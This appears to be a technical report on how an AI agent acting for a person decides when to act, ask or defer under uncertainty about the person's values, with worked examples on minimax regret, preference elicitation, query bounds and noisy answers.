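A coverage target such as 95% is only a convention unless it reflects how bad an error is compared with asking a question. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the rule for a machine that recognises characters and may refuse to classify a doubtful one. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of t, the machine should classify a character only when its probability of error is below t. More generally, an agent should act when the expected loss from acting is less than the loss from asking, provided that the answer would settle which action is best.

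In the five-option example with an estimate of 0.6, the agent's best guess is B. Choosing B loses 3 − 6w if w is below 1/2, where C is better, and 7w − 5 if w is above 5/7, where A is better. (D matters only at weights too low to affect the result.) Averaging these losses over a normal distribution gives an expected loss of 0.004 when the standard error is 0.05 and 0.094 when it is 0.1. If each question reduces utility by 0.05, the agent should act in the first case and ask in the second.

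The cost of asking also implies a confidence level. The expected loss equals the cost of 0.05 when the standard error is about 0.083, which puts the point where C overtakes B 1.2 standard errors below the estimate. Under the unanimity rule, the agent asks whenever its range extends past that point. It would therefore ask in the same cases if its ranges extended 1.2 standard errors each way, which corresponds to 77% confidence. If the cost is only 0.005, the matching level is about 95%. Other menus and estimates would give different levels, so no single confidence level is right for every decision. Coverage calibration is still useful because the calculation depends on an accurate standard error.

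Under Chow's rule, a question's only value is in the mistakes it prevents. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, argues that people also defer because they aren't sure, even when they don't expect anyone else to know better. For example, an investor may hand a decision to a fund manager whose fee is higher than any advantage in information could justify. In Hill's model, people decide for themselves if they have enough confidence for the decision at hand. Otherwise, they compare the disadvantage of deferring with a "cost of deciding", which rises with the confidence the decision requires. If the disadvantage of deferring is greater, they act on their best guess.

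Hill also sketches a combined model, in which the value of deferring is the value of the expected information plus the cost of deciding. This suits an agent that acts for someone else, if we interpret the cost of deciding as the person's interest in making the choice themselves. With a standard error of 0.05, a question that settles w is worth only 0.004 in prevented mistakes. If the person would give up 0.1 to make the choice personally, the agent should ask even at an asking cost of 0.05. The agent also needs this term when the person's values leave several options open, because no answer can then prevent a mistake and Chow's rule alone would never justify asking. However, the designer has to find out how much the person cares about choosing, which will vary from one decision to another.

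### Scoring answers that contain several options

Designers often set the width by testing several versions of a learner and keeping the one with the best score. If some versions return a single answer and others return sets, which one scores best depends on how much credit a set receives. Giving full credit to a set of two answers when one is correct would reward a learner for never settling on one answer, while giving no credit would reward guessing.

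A natural compromise is 0.5, the average score of a random pick from the two. In *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) derive a measure with an objective part and a part that depends on how much the decision-maker dislikes variable results. Someone indifferent to variability has no reason to prefer a certain 0.5 to an even chance of 0 or 1, but someone who dislikes it will value the pair at more than 0.5, commonly 0.65 or 0.8.

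Let s be the score for a pair that contains the correct answer, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely answers. A single answer scores p₁ on average and the pair scores s(p₁ + p₂), so the pair is better when

p₂/p₁ > (1 − s)/s.

At s = 0.5 the second answer would have to be more likely than the first, which is impossible. At 0.65 it has to be at least 54% as likely, and at 0.8 at least 25% as likely.

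If the menu contains only B and C, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, and the learner should return both options when p₁ is below s. If w is normally distributed, this rule determines the best range exactly.

| Score for a correct pair | Return both when the likelier option has a probability below | Best confidence level for w | Range around the estimate (standard error 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 0% | the estimate alone |
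| 0.65 | 65% | 30% | ± 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 60% | ± 0.04 |

Even a score of 0.8 favours a much narrower range than the 95% that statisticians usually use. A designer who uses 95% acts as if a correct pair were worth 0.975. This is Chow's rule again, with a question counted as 1 − s times as bad as an error. A score of 0.8 suits a designer who would accept five questions to prevent one mistake, and 0.975 suits one who would accept forty.

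The choice of score can also decide which of two learners comes out ahead. Suppose one learner gives single answers in 100 cases and gets 78 right. Another gives single answers in 60 cases, gets 57 right, and returns pairs in the other 40, all containing the correct answer. The second learner scores 77 if each pair counts for 0.5, just below the first learner's 78, but it scores 83 if a pair counts for 0.65 and 89 if it counts for 0.8. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) accordingly lets users set the trade-off between accuracy and precision.

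All of these scores assume that exactly one answer is correct. If the person's values permit both B and C, a learner that returns both should get full credit, but at s = 0.8 it scores lower than a learner that returns only B and is marked correct. Selecting learners by such a score would favour those that return one option even when the person's values permit several. A fairer test would compare the options a learner returns with those the target set permits, but it requires test cases in which people could say that more than one option was acceptable.

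## Narrowing the set by asking and observing

At a given confidence level, an agent's evidence limits how far it can narrow its utility set. To narrow the set further without accepting more risk of error, the agent needs new evidence, which it can get by asking the person questions or observing their choices.

Suppose w lies in [0.4, 0.6], where B and C are both maximal, and the person says they prefer C to B. That can only be true if w is below 0.5, so the agent deletes the other utility functions and is left with [0.4, 0.5). C is at least as good as every other option throughout that range, so the agent can take it under the unanimity rule.

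*UCP-Networks* (2013) describes the same step for utilities with several unknown weights. Each answer puts a linear constraint on the weights, and the agent keeps only the weights that satisfy it.

### Which questions are useful

Five options make ten pairs, so the agent could ask ten questions of the form "which of these two do you prefer?" When w lies in [0.4, 0.6], eight of them are useless because the agent already knows the answer. For example, the person will choose C over A, because A becomes better than C only when w reaches about 0.615. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) similarly note in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that an agent learns nothing by asking someone to compare an option with one that it dominates.

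The two useful questions are whether B is better than C and whether A is better than D. The ranking within each pair reverses at w = 0.5, so either answer settles the choice between B and C, even though the agent would never take A or D in this range. A question therefore has to separate the utility functions that favour one surviving option from those that favour another, but it doesn't have to mention those options.

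An answer can also rule out many functions without helping the agent choose. If w lies in [0.55, 0.65], asking the person to compare A and C splits the range at 0.615, but B is best on both sides. Or suppose the person cares about a third value, on which B and C both score 3. Even if the agent asked enough questions to learn that value's weight almost exactly, B and C would still be incomparable.

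How much an agent learns from watching a person choose depends on which options the person has. If the person picks B from all five, that one choice shows that B is best for them and that w is between 1/2 and 5/7. But an agent that only watches can't control which options the person has. If it sees the person pick B when the only alternative is E, it learns nothing about w, because B is better than E at every weight.

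If w can be anywhere in [0, 1], the best option changes at 2/7, 1/2 and 5/7. An agent that asks about B and C first can find the best option with two questions, because the first answer determines whether it should ask about C and D or about A and B next. If it has to choose its questions in advance, it needs all three. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies both situations, with questions chosen to maximize the worst-case utility of the final recommendation. For the five options, that worst case is 5 before any question and 6.5 after the question about B and C. The paper also proves that finding the best fixed questionnaire is NP-hard when the options form a discrete list.

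### Stopping when the possible loss is small

An agent doesn't need to know w exactly, or even which option is best, if the option it is considering can't be much worse than the best. Maximum regret, which the earlier tie-breaker was based on, is the most an option could fall short of the best option under any utility in the set.

B's maximum regret is 5 when w lies in [0, 1] and 0.6 when w lies in [0.4, 0.6]. An option's maximum regret can't rise when the utility set shrinks, because the maximum then covers fewer functions.

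*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that uses maximum regret to decide when to stop asking questions. The system finds the option with the lowest maximum regret. If that regret is above a level the designer has chosen, the system asks a question, updates the set of utility functions and tries again. Otherwise it stops, however many utility functions are left.

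Suppose the true weight is 0.3, and the agent starts with the interval [0, 1] and tolerates a regret of less than 2. It asks the person to choose between B and C, and they choose C, which narrows the interval to [0, 0.5]. D now has the lowest maximum regret, at 1.5, compared with 2 for C, so the agent stops asking and takes D. D is worth 7.0 and C is worth 7.1, so the loss is tiny, but the person may wonder why they chose C and got D. With a tolerance of 1, the agent would also ask the person to choose between C and D, and they would choose C again. The agent would then take C, with every weight from 2/7 to 1/2 still possible.

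Boutilier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on two realistic shopping problems, renting a car (26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations) and buying a house (20 attributes and about 48 million configurations). The buyers were simulated, with randomly drawn utilities. Each question asked whether the buyer's utility for some small combination of attributes was above a certain level. A real buyer would see this as a choice between that combination and a gamble.

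One strategy, "halve the largest gap", always asks about the utility parameter with the widest remaining interval. It comes with a guarantee. If the model has n parameters and a total initial uncertainty of m, regret is at most ε after

n × log₂(m/ε)

questions. Reducing the bound to a ninth of its starting level would take about 317 questions with 100 parameters. The "current solution" strategy has no such guarantee. It finds the option with the lowest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most, and asks only about parameters that affect those two.

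In practice the second strategy did much better. The car-rental problem had well over 100 parameters, and the strategy reduced regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% in 80 questions, and almost to zero in 160. In the house problem, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap did poorly on cars because many of its questions were about configurations that no rental company offered. It shrank the set quickly, but often in directions that didn't affect the choice.

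These are averages over 45 simulated buyers who never made a mistake. Eighty questions about gambles is a lot for somebody who wants to rent a car, and Boutilier and colleagues accept that sessions this long make more sense for high-stakes decisions.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, if an agent looks only one question ahead, the same shortlist can both offer the options the person is most likely to want and teach the agent the most when the person compares them.

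The best shortlist of k options minimises the most the person could lose by choosing from it instead of from the whole menu. The best question with k possible answers minimises the maximum regret that remains after the least helpful answer, given that the agent then picks the option with the lowest maximum regret. With five options, w in [0, 1] and k = 2, the best shortlist is A and D. As calculated earlier, someone who knows their own values and picks the better of the two loses at most 1.5. If the agent instead asks which of the two the person prefers, either answer halves the range of w and leaves an option with a maximum regret of 1.5, which matches the shortlist's value, as the theorem guarantees.

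The proof has two steps. First, using a list as a question is always at least as good as using it as a shortlist, because the agent can recommend whichever option the person names. Second, for any question, the agent's recommendations after each possible answer form a new shortlist. Someone who chooses freely from that shortlist does at least as well as someone who has to accept the recommendation that goes with their answer, so no question can beat the best shortlist.

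For example, applying the second step to B and C produces the shortlist of A and D. If the person says B, the agent's lowest-regret option is A, and if they say C, it is D. The shortlist of A and D has the same worst loss of 1.5, while a shortlist of B and C would have a worst loss of 2.

The best shortlist may leave out the best single recommendation. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example, five items have scores on two features, and the agent doesn't know how the person weights them. The item with the lowest maximum regret, 0.5, is a mediocre one that isn't best at any weight. The best pair consists of two specialised items whose maximum regrets are 0.65 and 0.75 separately, but asking the person to choose between them reduces the maximum regret to 0.07. Any pair that includes the mediocre item is a much poorer shortlist.

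The theorem assumes that people can identify the best item on the list. If they can't, showing them two extreme options is risky, as with the earlier section's shortlist of A and D for somebody who didn't know w.

### How many questions or corrections are enough

So far the agent has chosen its own questions. In practice, an agent usually has to handle whatever decisions come up, and a designer may want to know how often it will interrupt the user to ask.

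*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, provides a framework for this. For each input in a series, a learner must either make an accurate prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. Wrong predictions aren't allowed, so the learner's performance depends on how often it says "I don't know".

Suppose an agent that follows the unanimity rule starts with N utility functions, one of which is true, and the person always answers correctly by naming their best option. The agent defers only when no option is best under every function, so whatever the person names, at least one function ranks something else higher, and the agent can delete it. Each question removes at least one false function, so the agent asks at most N − 1 questions and never makes a wrong choice.

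With 1,024 functions, the agent could have to ask 1,023 questions. This worst case occurs when only one function disagrees with the rest at each decision. If mistakes are acceptable and each decision has only two options, the agent can instead follow the majority of its functions and let the person correct it. Each correction eliminates at least half of the remaining functions, so the agent makes at most 10 mistakes.

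An agent that is allowed one mistake can compromise by asking only when more than 32 functions are in the minority and following the majority otherwise. Each question then removes at least 33 functions, so the agent asks at most 31 questions before a mistake. After a mistake, at most 32 functions remain, and the agent needs at most 31 more questions. Allowing one mistake therefore reduces the worst case from 1,023 questions to 62.

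With infinitely many functions, an agent that tolerates no loss might ask forever, since each answer may remove very little of the range. Tolerating a small loss prevents this. Suppose w can be anywhere in [0, 1], all scores are between 0 and 10, every decision has two options, and the agent asks only if both options have a maximum regret above 0.5. The ranking of the two options then switches at a value of w at least 0.025 from either end of the range, so each answer removes at least that much and the agent asks fewer than 40 questions. If the agent instead acts on the midpoint of the range and the person corrects every loss above 0.5, each correction at least halves the range, and five corrections are enough.

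Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the second approach to d unknown weights. The agent performs a series of tasks for somebody whose values stay the same. Whenever its behaviour falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates what they would have done. The number of corrections is at most proportional to

d² × log(d/ε).

Their agent encloses the possible weights in an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, and acts on the weights at its centre. When a correction shows that the centre is wrong, the agent cuts the ellipsoid through the middle and fits a new one around the remaining half. Each cut reduces the volume, but it can't shrink forever, because weights very close to the true ones are also consistent with every correction and so are never cut away. The bound contains d² because, in higher dimensions, each cut shrinks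 the ellipsoid by a smaller fraction and there is more volume to remove.

This slow growth is an advantage of corrections, but the person has to notice each mistake and know the best response to it, and by then the damage has already happened. Corrections are a reasonable way to learn how somebody likes their files organised. When an action can't be reversed, even one mistake may be too many, so it is better to ask the longer list of questions.

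*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a condition under which learning is possible, rather than a comparable limit on interruptions. In its setting, a system produces several candidate responses to a prompt and has to select a good one. Every response is either good or bad. The learner trains on randomly drawn prompts, each with several responses labelled good or bad, and it may be wrong with a small probability.

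They prove that learning is possible exactly when the class of candidate reward functions has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of response pairs for which the class includes every way of making one response in each pair good and the other bad. If the class contains every reward function on an unlimited number of prompts, the dimension is infinite, and labels for one prompt give no information about another. If a response is good whenever its weighted score reaches a fixed level, and only the weight w is unknown, the dimension is at most 1. Low weights make one response in each pair good and high weights make the other good, so two pairs can't vary independently.

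In the proof, the learner is first trained to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates. There must also be enough candidates to include a good one. If each has at least a 20% chance of being good, 15 are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is. The learner never asks or defers after training, so the result gives no bound on how often a deployed agent will interrupt someone. Like the other bounds, it supports the general lesson that learning is quick only if the possible utilities have enough structure for one answer to inform many decisions.

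### When an answer is wrong

All the bounds on questions and corrections assume that every answer is correct. If an answer is wrong, the agent may delete the true utility function and be unable to recover it.

Suppose w is really 0.55 and the agent's range is [0.4, 0.6]. The person says by mistake that they prefer C to B. The agent deletes every weight above 0.5, including the right one, and takes C. That loses only 0.3, but the mistake also affects later decisions. Like the agent that learned from its own coin toss, this agent will now take D over A without asking, which loses 1.0.

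Long question sessions make such a mistake very likely. If 5% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, a session of 80 questions has a 98% chance of containing at least one error. Even at an error rate of 1%, the chance is 55%.

The agent may also never find out that an earlier answer was wrong. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their strategies never have the agent ask a question that the person could answer inconsistently, and Viappiani and Boutilier note that the current-solution strategy can never leave the set empty. This is convenient if the person is always right, but otherwise no later answer can expose an earlier error, because the agent asks only questions for which either answer fits what it already believes. A designer who expects mistakes should include some questions whose answers the agent thinks it knows.

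The usual alternative to deletion is to give every utility function a probability and adjust it after each answer. Suppose the agent thinks all weights in [0.4, 0.6] are equally likely and that 10% of answers are wrong. After "C over B", the probability that w is above 0.5 falls from 50% to 10%. If the person then answers the same question with "B over C", it returns to 50%, and two more answers of "B" raise it to almost 99%. An agent that deleted half the range after the first answer would still choose C.

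The link between shortlists and questions largely holds after the change. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that, under general assumptions, the shortlist with the highest expected utility is also the question with the highest expected value. In a later paper, Viappiani and Boutilier find that this result is robust to two common models of error. They see difficulty with noisy answers as the main limitation of the regret-based method.

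Probabilities never quite reach zero, however, so they never remove a function from the set. The agent must also choose a confidence level and keep only the most probable functions. It should repeat this selection after each new answer, using all the answers so far, so that functions it dropped earlier can return. At 90% confidence, the answer "C" in the example leaves [0.4, 0.5]. The contradictory answer "B" then restores almost the whole of [0.4, 0.6], and the agent asks again. Widening the set and asking again is right because the second answer shows that the evidence was weaker than it seemed.

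A simpler method is to delete a function only after several contradictions. With 20 questions and an error rate of 5%, an agent that deletes at the first contradiction loses the true function 64% of the time, compared with 1.6% if it waits for the fourth. The agent doesn't need a detailed model of the person's errors, but it learns more slowly because false functions also survive longer.

Both methods rely on errors being roughly independent. Someone who misunderstands a question may give the same wrong answer every time, and repeating it then makes the agent more confident in the error. The agent can check the answer better by rewording the question or asking about a different pair that divides the set at the same point. In the five-option example, it could ask about A and D after asking about B and C.

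Sometimes the person's answers are correct but the set doesn't contain their utility function. Suppose the menu includes F (6.4, 6.4), and the person says they prefer F to both B and C. F beats B only when w is below 7/15, and beats C only when w is above 8/15, so no value of w fits both answers. The person may care about balance. A utility equal to the lower of the two scores gives F 6.4 and B and C 5 each, which fits both answers, but the agent's set contains no such function.

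One such pair of answers isn't enough to conclude this. If the person judges each option's utility with an independent error of standard deviation 1, as in an earlier example, F will win both comparisons up to 22% of the time even when a single w is correct. But if the agent asks each question five times, the probability that F wins all ten comparisons is at most about 1 in 1,800 under any value of w. If F does win all ten, the agent should add new kinds of utility function, even though this widens the set and may bring back options it had ruled out. Assigning probabilities to values of w would not help, because the probability would concentrate around w = 0.5 and the agent would attribute the person's consistent answers to chance.

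Standard "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning has the same weakness, because it covers only learners that can represent the truth without error. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as a major limitation and develops a version that allows some error.

### Utilities that no behaviour can separate

Even with perfect answers, several utility functions may predict exactly the same behaviour. In the simplest case, one function doubles every utility in another or adds 3 to all of them, which changes no preference. Failing to detect this difference is harmless unless the agent uses a rule that depends on the scale, such as minimum regret.

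*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for agents that learn a reward for each step of a task. It works out which changes to the reward each type of data would fail to reveal, and whether those changes matter for the designer's purpose. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one adds 5 points whenever someone enters the kitchen and subtracts 5 whenever they leave. If rewards simply add up, the extra terms change the total by the same amount for every route between the same start and finish. The person's choice of route can't reveal whether the extra terms are there, but this doesn't matter for choosing a route, because the terms don't affect which route is best.

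Other ambiguities cause problems only when the environment changes. If a path leads to a beach half the time and to a cliff the other half, someone's willingness to take it reveals the average value they place on the two destinations, but not how much they value each one. An agent can predict their choices on that path perfectly and still not know what to do when a new path leads only to the cliff. In this report's terms, a utility set can have no width on the current menu but considerable width on the next one.

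The hardest thing to learn is how people's choices relate to their values. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that any behaviour is compatible with very different values if the agent doesn't already know how the person makes decisions. Someone who always picks C over B may prefer C, or may prefer B and reliably choose badly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the second explanation can be about as simple as the first.

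In milder, more realistic versions, a person may always choose as if w were 0.45, either because that is their true weight or because their true weight is 0.55 and they have a steady bias of 0.1 towards the second value. Observing more choices would make the agent certain about the 0.45 but would not show which explanation is correct. If the designer thinks a bias of that size is plausible, the set should run from 0.45 to 0.55, and further observation of choices will not narrow it. The agent needs another kind of information, such as whether the person later regrets these choices.

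With one utility and the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to the utility is the only change that doesn't affect the answers. Having several utilities adds further ambiguities, so Drago and colleagues aim only for a model that is *observationally equivalent* to the person, meaning that it gives every answer the same probability. In their model, the probabilities depend on the total of the differences between two options and on how spread out those differences are. With three values, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same total and the same spread, so they lead to identical answers. But with (3, 0, 0) the first option is at least as good on every value, while with (2, 2, −1) it is worse on one. Even unlimited comparisons can therefore leave the agent unsure whether the values conflict over a particular pair.

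### When to stop learning

If the person's values rank every option, learning can continue until one option is best or the remaining regret is small. If those values leave w open between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent shouldn't expect to reach a single utility, and it may not reach its regret target either. B and C each have a maximum regret of 0.6 in that range, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.5 will keep asking. If the person can answer only "B" or "C", one arbitrary answer will halve the range, and the agent will stop with a set that is too narrow.

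The agent therefore needs to recognise when the remaining disagreement comes from the person's values. The most direct method is to let people answer "incomparable". An agent that has only forced choices can still find some evidence by comparing the person's choices on small trade-offs with their choices on large ones.

B and C change order at w = 0.5, and so do A and D, but the second pair involves much larger gains and losses. Suppose the person has a single weight of 0.55 and makes errors of standard deviation 1 when judging each option. The larger difference between A and D is easier to see, so answers about that pair will be more consistent. Now suppose the person has no settled weight and draws a new one for each forced choice from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each answer then depends only on whether the weight drawn is above or below 0.5,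 so answers about both pairs will be equally consistent.

| Person | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over D |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, noisy judgement | 58% | 76% |
| Several weights, no noise | 69% | 69% |

If larger trade-offs don't make the answers more consistent, the agent has some reason to think that the person's values conflict. Telling 58% from 76% reliably would take about 100 answers to each question, which is far too many for most people, so the agent would have to combine evidence from many pairs. The test can also mislead, because if people's errors grow in proportion to the size of the trade-off, a person with one weight will produce the same pattern as a person with several. Like any test based on forced choices, it also can't detect a conflict that someone always settles the same way.

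The agent can also look at how its uncertainty responds to data to judge whether the range reflects its own ignorance or the person's preferences. Ignorance about a fixed weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of relevant answers, so four times as many answers should halve the range. If a model that allows for varying weights keeps finding a spread of about 0.1 as the data grow, the spread is probably in the person's preferences. The agent can then stop trying to find the "real" weight. It should keep at least the utilities at the two ends of the range, since those in between don't widen it.

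With more than two values, the agent may not know how many utilities it needs. Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows the number, because the designer can say which objectives matter. Finding the smallest number that reproduces a given partial order is NP-hard, and even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. In practice, a designer can try several numbers and keep the smallest one that predicts new answers well. An extra utility would widen the set without good reason, while a missing one would make the agent rank options that the person can't.

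An agent that stops narrowing the set shouldn't stop permanently. Viappiani and Boutilier mention evidence from behavioural economics that people often construct preferences while making a decision, instead of revealing ones they already had. Someone who can't rank two jobs today may be able to after visiting both cities. The agent should accept such a change when the person reports it, because the target set has become smaller. But repeated questioning might push the person into inventing a preference to end the conversation. Once the agent has good evidence that B and C are unranked, it can ask which one the person wants this time, without treating the answer as a measurement of w.
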